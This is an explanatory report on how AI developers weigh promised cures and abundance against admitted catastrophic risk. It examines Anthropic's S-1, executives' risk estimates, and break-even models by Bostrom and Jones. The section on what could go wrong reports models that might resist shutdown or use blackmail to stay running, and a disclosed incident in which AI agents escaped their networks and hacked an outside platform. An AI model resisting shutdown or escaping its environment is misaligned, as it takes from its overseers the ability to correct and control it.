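# AI developers' promises of cures, abundance and faster science as a justification for risk

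## Frontier developers, catastrophic risk and the net-benefit defence

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems promise that the technology will cure diseases, make people richer and speed up science, but they also warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, one of these companies, made both claims to investors within about two weeks in autumn 2026. On 26 October it published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", where existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease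 and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*).

Anthropic had already made both claims in its S-1. According to LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests*, it wrote of "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". The combination did not deter buyers. The market valued the company at roughly $1.8 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, on 19 November, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

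It is debatable how much the warning reflects Anthropic's own beliefs. The finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. A company that has disclosed a danger is also harder to sue for hiding it. By contrast, the blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Amodei has described the same dangers at length in essays that securities law did not require, so legal caution is at most part of the explanation for the warning.

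Other companies make similar promises. Financial Express reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of cures for all diseases within the next decade, and that Elon Musk expects AI to give everyone medical care as good as the US president's.

### The developers and their goal

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is a program that acquires its abilities through training on very large amounts of text and other data, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Researchers who had left OpenAI over safety concerns founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The two firms are now close rivals, and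 both compete with xAI, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2026 Amodei nevertheless called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, echoed him.

These companies hope to build what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that outperforms Nobel-level experts in most relevant fields and can act on its own for long periods. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that such a system could do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving instructions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments. It could take on tasks lasting days or weeks and ask for clarification when needed, as a good employee would. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could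 divide up a large project. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks it could be one to two years away or considerably further off.

The definition matters because the largest promises and the most serious warnings are both about this future system. Amodei is describing what powerful AI might do when he talks about compressing a century of medical progress into a decade, and he concedes that results so far are early. He also says powerful AI is the level of capability at which he begins to worry about civilisation as a whole.

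### What could go wrong

Developers name three main kinds of catastrophe. The most familiar is misuse, in which people use a model to do harm they could not have done without it, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that criminals had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks and that misuse in biology could do greater harm.

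Loss of control means the AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. Milder cases have already happened outside the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had used unknown software flaws to escape their networks during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models.

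Power could become concentrated even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly. A government or company that was the only one with powerful AI might gain lasting control over everyone else. Anthropic gives the example of an authoritarian state that becomes much harder to dislodge by using AI for surveillance and repression.

Amodei also lists mass unemployment and the upheaval that very rapid change might bring among the risks. He thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully", though he has put the chance that AI leads to a disastrous outcome at between 10% and 25%.

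### The net-benefit defence

A company whose product might cause a catastrophe needs a reason to keep making it. The net-benefit defence is the claim that a company may rightly make or sell a hazardous product because the product's benefits to society exceed its harms.

Suppose a heart drug prevents 100 deaths a year among 10,000 patients but causes 10 by destroying the liver (the numbers are invented). The manufacturer admits the 10 deaths but argues that doctors should prescribe the drug because it saves 90 more people than it kills. This is a respectable way to reason, and regulators approve chemotherapy on similar grounds. Banning the heart drug would also lead to deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei appeals to deaths of this kind when he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

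But the defence can fail even if the figure of 100 prevented deaths is accurate. Suppose an older drug prevents 95 deaths among the same patients without damaging their livers. Switching to the new drug would then prevent five more deaths from heart disease but cause ten from liver failure. Or suppose a cheap blood test could identify most of the patients whose livers are in danger. The 100 prevented deaths would then be a good reason to sell the drug with the test, but no reason to sell it without the test.

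It also matters who bears the harm. A patient takes the pill to protect their own heart, after a doctor has explained the danger, and is free to refuse. If a city put the same drug in the tap water, it might still save more people than it killed, but many of the dead would have had no heart disease and no choice. Frontier AI is closer to the tap water, because someone who has never used Claude could die in an epidemic that a terrorist planned with a model's help. In a passage of its S-1 quoted in Turner (2026), *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, Anthropic says that "AI has unusually large externalities, both positive and negative", meaning benefits and harms that fall on people outside the transaction. Anthropic adds that looking after these effects is to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company.

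Drugs and AI also differ in what can be done after a mistake. If a drug causes liver failure, cases come to light a few at a time, so a regulator can withdraw the drug and the manufacturer can compensate the families. An AI catastrophe might make both remedies impossible. CBS News reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. Anyone who uses the net-benefit defence for AI therefore has to show much more than that AI does some good.

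### Four questions about a promised benefit

A promise is concrete to the extent that it states what will happen, how much, by when, on what conditions and what would show it false. Amodei's forecast about cancer has a deadline, and elsewhere in the same video he adds a condition, "if we do this right". He doesn't say what "relic" means. It could be a disease that nobody catches, one that nobody dies of, or one that doctors can cure in patients who can pay. In 2036 his supporters and critics could therefore look at the same death statistics and still disagree about whether he had been right. Anthropic was more guarded in its formal filing, which gave investors no assurance that "the expected positive impact" would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

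Once a gain has arrived, attributing it means working out how much of it a given product caused and how much came from other tools, people or events. Anthropic says in the S-1 that it has begun to "directly make biological discoveries with Claude", including a molecular machine that might become a gene-editing tool. To judge Claude's share, an outsider would need to know what biologists already knew about the machine, who chose and ran the experiments, and whether existing software would have found the same thing.

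The counterfactual baseline is the alternative course of events against which someone measures a benefit. On the day of the listing, Amodei hoped that in future "fewer families miss a cure by just a few years", Business Today reported. This wording implies that the cure would arrive anyway and that AI makes it arrive sooner. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and AI brings the cure forward from 2045 to 2040, AI saves up to 500,000 people. That is an enormous good, but the phrase "AI cured it" brings to mind a far larger number, everyone who would ever have died of the disease. People may also disagree about which baseline to use. One person may compare today's pace of development with a world that has no AI, and another with a world in which developers build the same systems five years later and with better safeguards.

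An independent check is a test of a claim by someone who does not gain from the result and has enough access to discover if the claim is false. Drug companies face such a check because they must give their trial data to a regulator who can refuse approval. Investors who read about cures in Anthropic's prospectus had no comparable protection. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the notice, standard on American share offerings, that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The securities regulator enforces disclosure rules but does not try to establish whether AI will cure cancer.

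### Narrow AI and general-purpose models

Much of the best-known evidence that AI helps medicine comes from narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The usual example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot write an email, search the internet or break into a computer network. A protein is a chain of small chemical units that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the order of the units. It has done so for more than 200 million proteins, and researchers can use the predictions to look for places where a drug might attach.

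A general-purpose model such as Claude can do all of those things. Its developer trains it on material from nearly every field, and the same model can then write software, summarise a contract or plan an experiment. Both the promises and the dangers are broad because the model's abilities are. A model that can find a weakness in a hospital's software can help engineers repair it or help a criminal shut the hospital down. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would be a much more capable general-purpose system.

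The distinction matters for the net-benefit defence because speakers often cite the successes of narrow systems when they make promises about AI in general. Hassabis has pointed to AlphaFold to illustrate how quickly AI can advance research. Yet, as NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* points out, AlphaFold's success does not mean that scientists can cure cancer or Alzheimer's within a decade, since a promising molecule must still go through long tests of safety and effectiveness. The inference has a second gap, which is probably more important for the question of risk. A society could have AlphaFold without building any system that might resist shutdown. AlphaFold's benefits are therefore a reason to build more tools like it, but using them to justify the risks of general-purpose models requires a separate argument.

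In practice, the boundary between general-purpose and narrow systems is blurred. A general-purpose model can operate narrow tools, and Amodei says that researchers already use Claude in work on protein folding, drug design and clinical trial administration. If Claude proposes candidate drugs and a narrow program predicts which will bind to their target, both contribute to the result. Narrow systems can also be harmful. A chemist could search for poisons with a program that screens drug candidates for toxicity.

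## How developers put promised benefits beside admitted risks

### What the stated probabilities cover

In September 2025 Amodei told an Axios conference in Washington that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". According to Mint, he put the chance of a highly positive result at 75%, and by a bad result he meant AI destabilising society, threatening human existence or enabling severe misuse. The 25% therefore covers much more than extinction. It would presumably include a terrorist attack that killed a million people, and might include a lasting dictatorship in which nobody died. Mint's account gives no time frame for these outcomes. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for AI to turn out moderately useful and moderately harmful. They are probably better read as a rough statement of how worried Amodei is than as a forecast that someone could later score.

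Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the study of how to get AI systems to act as people intend. On 9 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the best human minds, and was not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his own, not an official Anthropic one, and that he later called the risk from today's models low.

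Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% refer to different outcomes, so Hubinger isn't necessarily more hopeful. Hubinger's figure is the chance that everyone dies by about 2036, while Amodei's includes extinction among other outcomes. One person could consistently hold both, giving 10% to extinction and another 15% to everything else that might go very wrong.

Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has given similar odds for different outcomes. In autumn 2024 he put the chance that AI would go bad at 10% to 20%, and on Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has declined to give a figure. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that giving a number would suggest a precision nobody has, though he considers the risk above zero and probably not negligible.

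Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the outcomes he fears instead of giving odds. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he warns that people might give up control, deliberately or by accident, and be unable to take it back, and that power might become concentrated in one person, company or country.

In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability or date. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could have signed it, since even that risk is worth a great deal of effort to avoid.

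All these figures describe what might happen to the world, given how the speaker expects everyone to behave. They don't measure how much of the danger comes from the speaker's own company, or how much the danger would fall if that company slowed down. Anyone judging Anthropic's decision to train its next model would need to know both.

### Four uses of a promised benefit

People can cite the same promised benefit for different purposes. In the invented example of the heart drug that prevents 100 deaths and causes 10, the manufacturer might cite the 100 patients to persuade a regulator to tolerate the 10 deaths. This makes the benefit a reason to accept the risk. A safety officer might cite the same patients when asking for money to develop a blood test that would make the drug safer, so that it could stay on the market. Here the benefit is a reason to reduce the risk. The founder might explain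 her motive by saying that she went into medicine because her father had a bad heart. The sales department might print the number on a poster to advertise the drug.

Only the manufacturer is making the net-benefit defence. The other three may be sincere, but they have not argued that the benefits justify 10 deaths.

Altman came closest to the manufacturer's argument in a Politico interview published in early October 2026. He said OpenAI differs from stricter safety advocates in thinking the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for the freedom it gives people. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* that Altman would refuse a bargain that ruled out all major hacks, scams and misuse. Altman expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm.

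This compares benefits with harms, but it covers less than Tangermann's headline suggests. Victims can recover from most scams and hacks. According to Politico's summary, reproduced in the profile *Sam Altman* on the interview site CEOInterviews.AI, Altman wants companies to accept "some bounded risks while taking catastrophic risks seriously". He has also said that a year earlier OpenAI could reasonably have released a model that was "maybe a little unsafe" so that people could benefit from it, but that models are now too capable for that. He is therefore not arguing here that cures would make up for a chance of extinction.

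He doesn't say where a bounded risk ends. A stolen password is bounded, but a hack that cut off a country's electricity in winter might not be. The developer will often have to decide whether a risk is bounded before anyone knows how much damage a model can do, and it has a commercial reason to say that it is.

Amodei's story about his father is mainly about motive. According to Fortune (2025), he gets very angry when people call him a doomer, roughly someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He explained that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. Business Today reported that the illness was hepatitis C. The story is a reply to critics who think that someone who talks so much about danger must not care about the benefits, and it also explains why delay troubles him. It doesn't show how much danger other people should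 accept to avoid delay, just as a parent's death from a badly tested medicine wouldn't show that all medicines should arrive later.

Whether a promise is advertising depends largely on who hears it and what the speaker wants from them. At the groundbreaking of a data centre in Michigan in June 2026, Altman described the site as a place where cancer gets cured. His listeners could accept or oppose the data centre. Amodei's forecast that cancer would become a relic of the past appeared in a video for investors who were deciding whether to buy shares. He may have believed the forecast, but it still helped to sell the shares. In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026), the journalist Ana Maria Constantin argued that the $2 trillion valuation backers then expected rested almost entirely on what the technology would do in future. If she is right, the promised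 benefits were a large part of what investors were buying.

### Benefit as a reason to reduce the risk

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei mostly goes through the dangers of powerful AI and proposes defences against each. He tells readers that once people have dealt with these dangers, there is "a hugely better world on the other side". He made a similar argument at the start of his 2024 essay on the benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained that he concentrates on risks because they are what stands between humanity and a good future. He now says he wrote that essay to give people "something inspiring to fight for".

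The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose powerful AI would save 10 million lives a year if it went well, and nobody if it went badly. With a 75% chance of success, it would save 7.5 million a year on average. Safety work that raised the chance to 85% would save another million a year. If that work delayed the technology by a year, 7.5 million fewer lives would be saved, and the safer system would take seven and a half years to make up the loss. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the people a catastrophe would kill. Counting them would strengthen the case for waiting.) A larger benefit makes the safety work more valuable, but it also increases the loss from each year of delay in the same proportion, so it gives people a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful.

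The essay contains no overall probability of catastrophe. Amodei says nothing in it should convey "certainty or even likelihood", and he rejects the idea that AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people. He thinks humanity's odds are good. If he still held the view he gave four months earlier, those odds would be three to one in humanity's favor.

A person could accept everything Amodei says about the better world and still want all developers to stop until they had made the technology safe, so Amodei needs a further reason to keep building. In the essay, he argues that stopping, or even slowing down substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on.

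That reason does not depend on cures, because someone who expected nothing good from powerful AI, but was sure that somebody would build it, might still prefer a careful builder to a careless one. If every rival, including those in China, had agreed to stop and Anthropic could verify it, Anthropic could no longer cite its rivals as a reason to keep building despite a 25% chance of disaster. The promised benefits would have to justify the risk on their own. Amodei does not say in the essay what he would do in that case. His later call for a coordinated slowdown suggests that he would accept some delay in the benefits for the sake of safety, though a slowdown is much less than a halt.

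Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, also described competition as the main motive. In a post reported by CBS News, he wrote that his former colleagues understand what is at stake but believe they have to build the technology themselves, despite its dangers, because they trust nobody else to be careful. Coxon considers this a gamble with other people's lives and had no wish to flatter Anthropic, but his account agrees with Amodei's essay that the company keeps building mainly because of what others might do.

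Amodei does treat the benefits as a reason to accept risk when he discusses regulation. He warns that government intervention can "destroy economic value" and wants rules to impose the smallest burden that will work. He would support much stronger action if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He is therefore willing to leave some danger in place for now, partly to avoid losing benefits, though he never presents the essay as a defence of such a trade-off. His position may be sensible, since bad rules could delay useful medicines without making anyone safer. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of the essay but criticised its lack of stronger calls to action and its treatment of people more worried than Amodei.

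The title's comparison to adolescence also makes it easy to overlook that companies have a choice. Amodei calls the present period a "rite of passage", both turbulent and inevitable. Children inevitably become adolescents, but Anthropic's managers decide whether to train each more capable model, and they could wait.

Near the end of the essay, Amodei concedes that the rewards of AI can work against safety. He writes that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made, and that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain it at all. He calls this "the trap". He is referring more to money and power than to medicine, but a system that could cure most diseases would also be worth a fortune, so the promise of cures adds to the temptation to build AI before it is safe.

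### The leaders' doubts about "AI will cure cancer"

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had fed an American backlash against AI, particularly against data centres, and urged him to advocate more positively for his industry. Amodei replied on X on 15 August that he had given risks and benefits about equal weight, and that the public's hostility came from a much older distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry (*Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, The Indian Express, 2026).

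He did not think cheerful marketing would help. In an extract published by Willison (2026), he wrote that the promise of AI curing cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it deceptive. He thought "actually curing cancer" would work. He said that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

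Amodei said that people find the slogan deceptive, but he did not call it deceptive himself. According to Business Today, he predicted in the same post that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubted the slogan's power to persuade but remained confident about the cures.

According to the Russian translation in Профиль's *Кризис доверия к ИИ исправит создание лекарства от рака, заявили в Anthropic* (2026), Amodei also said he did not want to make empty promises before Anthropic achieved something real. He promised that the whole world would hear about it when that happened, and he considered it his duty to speak honestly about the risks until then. Less than three months later he gave investors his forecast about "relics of the past". He could reply that a forecast is not an empty promise if he believes it and attaches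 the condition "if we do this right". But nobody had cured cancer yet, so by his own account in August most of the public would have found the forecast deceptive.

Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, made a more substantial criticism. According to The Indian Express, she agreed with Amodei about the cliché but complained that people assume smarter models will lead directly to cures. She thinks much of the infrastructure needed to turn smarter models into cures is missing, and that without it the world could have superintelligent AI with an incomplete picture of human biology, which would delay cures by years. Simo still believes that AI can cure all diseases. Her objection matters for the net-benefit defence because, if she is right, the dangerous capability could arrive well before the benefit that is supposed to justify it.

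Altman said in autumn 2026 that he hates the slogan. His forecasts have also become more cautious. In December 2025 he hoped that models would be "curing diseases" in five years (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Could Cure Diseases*). By October 2026 he hoped that AI would identify a candidate treatment for one major disease within a couple of years, and noted that it would still need testing and regulatory review (EconoTimes, *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*). The two hopes are compatible, but the later one is much easier to check. The New World's satirical column *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* mocked him in August 2026 for an apparent U-turn on how soon the breakthroughs would come.

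Some of the exaggeration comes from journalists. IBTimes UK wrote that Altman "forecasts that AI will eliminate diseases within five years", but in the words it quoted, he expressed a hope and did not mention eliminating anything.

Even a real cure might not restore trust. Constantin reported that an OpenAI employee told Amodei in reply that the drug industry constantly produces medical advances and is still one of the least trusted. People would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the power. One could add safety to her list, because a cure for cancer would prove that AI can do enormous good but not that the next model couldn't help someone make a biological weapon.

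### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

Some critics think the developers' warnings are sales talk rather than admissions against their own interest. The physician Vinay Prasad wrote in September 2026 that he had never seen a business advertise itself so heavily with the motto "Be careful, we might kill you". He argued that people who believe a program could wipe out humanity will more readily believe that it can give medical advice as well as a doctor or write software as well as an engineer. Talk of danger could also persuade governments to pass rules that keep new competitors out. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, made a similar argument against Amodei in August, saying that governments often let wealthy industry groups shape the rules.

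Prasad thinks the people who predict extinction and the people who predict a cure for cancer in five years both mean what they say. But he has heard many sincere predictions that failed, such as the promise that by 2015 doctors would use a patient's genes to choose the right blood pressure pill.

The main problem with this objection is that the warnings also do the companies some harm. Baker, an investor, blamed them for opposition to data centres, which developers need in order to grow. Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the industry talks too much about extinction and lost jobs and fails to explain the benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). It would be odd for him to want less of this talk if fear helped sales. Constantin cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited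 about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey does not show that the warnings caused this, but it gives little sign that they work as marketing.

A company that keeps telling officials its product threatens national security can't be sure they will restrict only its competitors. Профиль reported that around the end of May 2026 the US government made Anthropic close its most advanced models to all foreign users, and that access later returned only for approved groups and trusted partners. The government may have been responding to what the models could do rather than to anything Amodei had said.

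Risk disclosures help protect a company from lawsuits by its investors, but not from lawsuits by the family of someone killed in an attack that its model made possible. The family's lawyers could use years of the company's public warnings as evidence that it had foreseen the harm, which would make its choice of safeguards harder to defend.

The warnings may therefore attract some audiences and repel others. A bank choosing a model, or a general worried about China, might be impressed to hear that the technology is dangerously powerful, while a family living next to a planned data centre might sign a petition against it. A researcher also has no obvious commercial reason to announce, as Hubinger did, that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence. CBS News reported that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support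 an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, a policy that could slow their own employers.

If the critics are right that the companies exaggerate how powerful their systems will become, the promised cures are less likely too, because they depend on the same forecast. A defender of the companies could not dismiss the warnings as hype and still expect all the promised cures. But weaker systems might not reduce the benefits and the dangers equally. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that AI can become "very useful or very dangerous" without matching every human ability, so long as it surpasses enough of them. Curing most diseases would take success in many areas of biology and then years of trials in patients, whereas a criminal trying to shut down hospitals might need only a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into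 computers.

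## The argument that the benefits justify the risk

A net-benefit defence of frontier AI needs five premises in its strongest form:

1. The benefits of powerful AI would be very large.
2. Frontier development would cause those benefits.
3. People could not get them at much less risk, for instance from narrow AI or by going more slowly.
4. The chance of catastrophe is low enough for the trade to be worth it.
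5. The developers may make this trade on everyone's behalf.

A critic has to reject only one of these to resist the conclusion. Someone might expect AI to cure cancer at little risk and still object that a narrow system could do it with even less risk. Someone else might think the benefits are worth the risk but deny that a company has the right to take it, just as you might agree that a neighbour's investment is wise and still object if he makes it with your savings.

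Even if the benefits are as large as the developers promise and only frontier AI can deliver them soon, two questions remain: how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the benefits no longer justified the risk, and who may decide whether to take that risk.

### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to making this argument openly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him without the operation. Bostrom argues that everyone now alive is in a similar position, because everyone is going to die and superintelligence might cure ageing. He calculates that people alive today could live longer on average even if AI were very likely to kill them all.

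In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper shocked readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, finds that a short pause before deployment is often best, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He does not argue that companies may decide for everyone. Häggström complains that these caveats allow Bostrom to publish reckless conclusions and then disown them. This seems a little unfair, since Bostrom states the main restriction in his subtitle, and philosophers often examine one moral view at a time. Häggström is probably right, though, that some readers will remember the numbers and forget the restriction.

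The developers' leaders mostly imply that the benefits justify the risk. Amodei promises cures and keeps building despite the 25% risk he estimates, but his appeal to what rivals would do concerns how much danger Anthropic adds, not whether cures are worth that risk. Altman accepts some harm, but not catastrophes. Neither man's reasoning shows that a company has the right to make that choice for everyone else.

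### How many extra years would make up for the risk

To estimate how large the benefits would have to be to justify the risk, suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, that only they count, and that a catastrophe would kill them all at once. Bostrom also uses 40 years, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30).

Let p be the chance of catastrophe and G the number of years that success would add to the average life. Without AI, people can expect 40 more years. With AI, they can expect (1 − p) × (40 + G). The two are equal when

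G = 40 × p / (1 − p)

With a 25% chance of catastrophe, G is 13.3 years. People would then have a three-in-four chance of living another 53.3 years, which averages out at 40. With a 10% chance, success would have to add only 4.4 years. (Amodei's 25% covers more than extinction, so it serves here only as an illustration.)

These gains are averages over everyone alive. If new treatments reached only half of humanity, each person in that half would need to gain 26.7 years for a 25% risk to break even. Those years must also be in addition to any that medicine would have added without frontier AI.

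In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes a much larger gain, with people keeping the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life and living about 1,400 years on average. He calculates that this gain would justify any risk of extinction below 97%, while a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 33.3%. The 97% threshold therefore depends on a cure for ageing, which goes well beyond curing cancer or Alzheimer's.

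The calculation also treats every year as equally valuable, which implies that people should be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept this bet. When he gives less weight to each additional year, longer delays become worthwhile, but substantial risks can still be acceptable.

The average does not describe everyone's position either. At a 25% risk, a woman with eight years left to live needs success to add 2.7 years to her life to break even, while her grandson, with 70 years left, needs 23.3. If AI would add 13.3 years to every life, the gamble would be worth taking for her but not for him. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence early.

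### If some people survive, or future people count

A catastrophe that spared some people would lower the break-even point. If it killed half of humanity and the survivors lived their normal 40 more years, a 25% risk would require a gain of 6.7 years instead of 13.3. That assumption helps the developers' case, because the survivors would probably live shorter and poorer lives. A lasting dictatorship that killed nobody would not affect the calculation, although most people would give up a great deal to avoid one.

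Adding up years of life can also give results that almost nobody would accept. Suppose 100 people each have 40 years left, or 4,000 in total. If someone killed 97 of them so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each, the total would rise to 4,200. Choosing the three by lottery would give each person the same chance of dying as a 97% risk of extinction, but it would hardly make the killing acceptable. Some people also think extinction is worse than the sum suggests. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) notes that a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population are equally dangerous to an individual, yet many people feel that the two should be weighed differently.

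One reason is that extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later. Suppose we count one future generation, as large as today's population, whose members would each live 80 years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 120 years of life for each person now alive, instead of 40. If only people alive today benefited from AI, each would need to gain 40 years to justify a 25% risk. If the next generation benefited equally, each person in both generations would need to gain 20. As more future generations were counted, all benefiting equally, the gain needed per person would approach 26.7 years.

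Counting future people makes the gamble harder to justify, though it could still be justified if the benefits last as long as humanity does. Counting them does more to strengthen the case for waiting, because someone due to be born in 2200 would lose little if AI arrived five years later but would never exist if humanity died out before then.

### Growth against extinction in Jones's model

The calculation so far leaves out wealth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modeled how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely, so he does not claim to give an exact one.

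In the simpler version of his model, AI makes consumption per person (roughly, what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10% a year. American growth has averaged about 2% for the past 150 years. Each year of using the AI also carries a 1% chance of extinction. People choose how many years to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains.

People deciding whether to run the AI for another year have to compare 10% more consumption with a 1% chance of dying. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes annually. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. Because the gain is 10%, people should go ahead.

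As they become richer, however, their lives become more valuable relative to what they spend. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the 1% risk costs as much as the growth is worth and they should stop. In Jones's notation, they stop when

v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the annual chance of extinction.

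How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, however rich they already are, and they should run the AI for 40 years. If they survive, they will be 55 times richer, but they will have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and they should stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having taken a total risk of 4%. When gamma is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having taken a total risk of 2%.

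If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, it would cost 12% of consumption in the first year, more than the 10% gain, so people should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of gamma. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up". With gamma at 1, the difference between them decides whether people should use AI for 40 years or not at all, and nobody can currently estimate the danger that precisely.

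When gamma is 2 or more, money can improve life only up to a limit. With gamma at 2 and death counted as zero, a year of average American life today is worth 6 by Jones's numbers, and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Someone risking 6 to gain 1 would need very good odds. Economists often use values of gamma above 1, and Jones finds a gamma of 1 unappealing because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for immediate infinite wealth. But these figures assume American living standards. A family that can't afford enough food would gain far more from growth, and Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to accept the risk.

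### Why longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single one, which people take when they adopt AI. It also allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, and so raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He calculates the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting in each case:

| What AI brings | Gamma about 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
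|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and a halved death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and a halved death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With gamma at 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 percentage points. This is because extra income makes the years people already have slightly better, and less so as they grow richer, whereas a longer life gives them more years. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, because both affect whether people stay alive.

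Longer lives would justify a large risk even without faster growth. With a halved death rate and ordinary 2% growth, the acceptable risk in Jones's formula is still about 26% when gamma is 2. The simpler calculation, in which success doubles people's remaining years, would allow a risk of 50%. Jones's figure is lower mainly because he gives less weight to later years.

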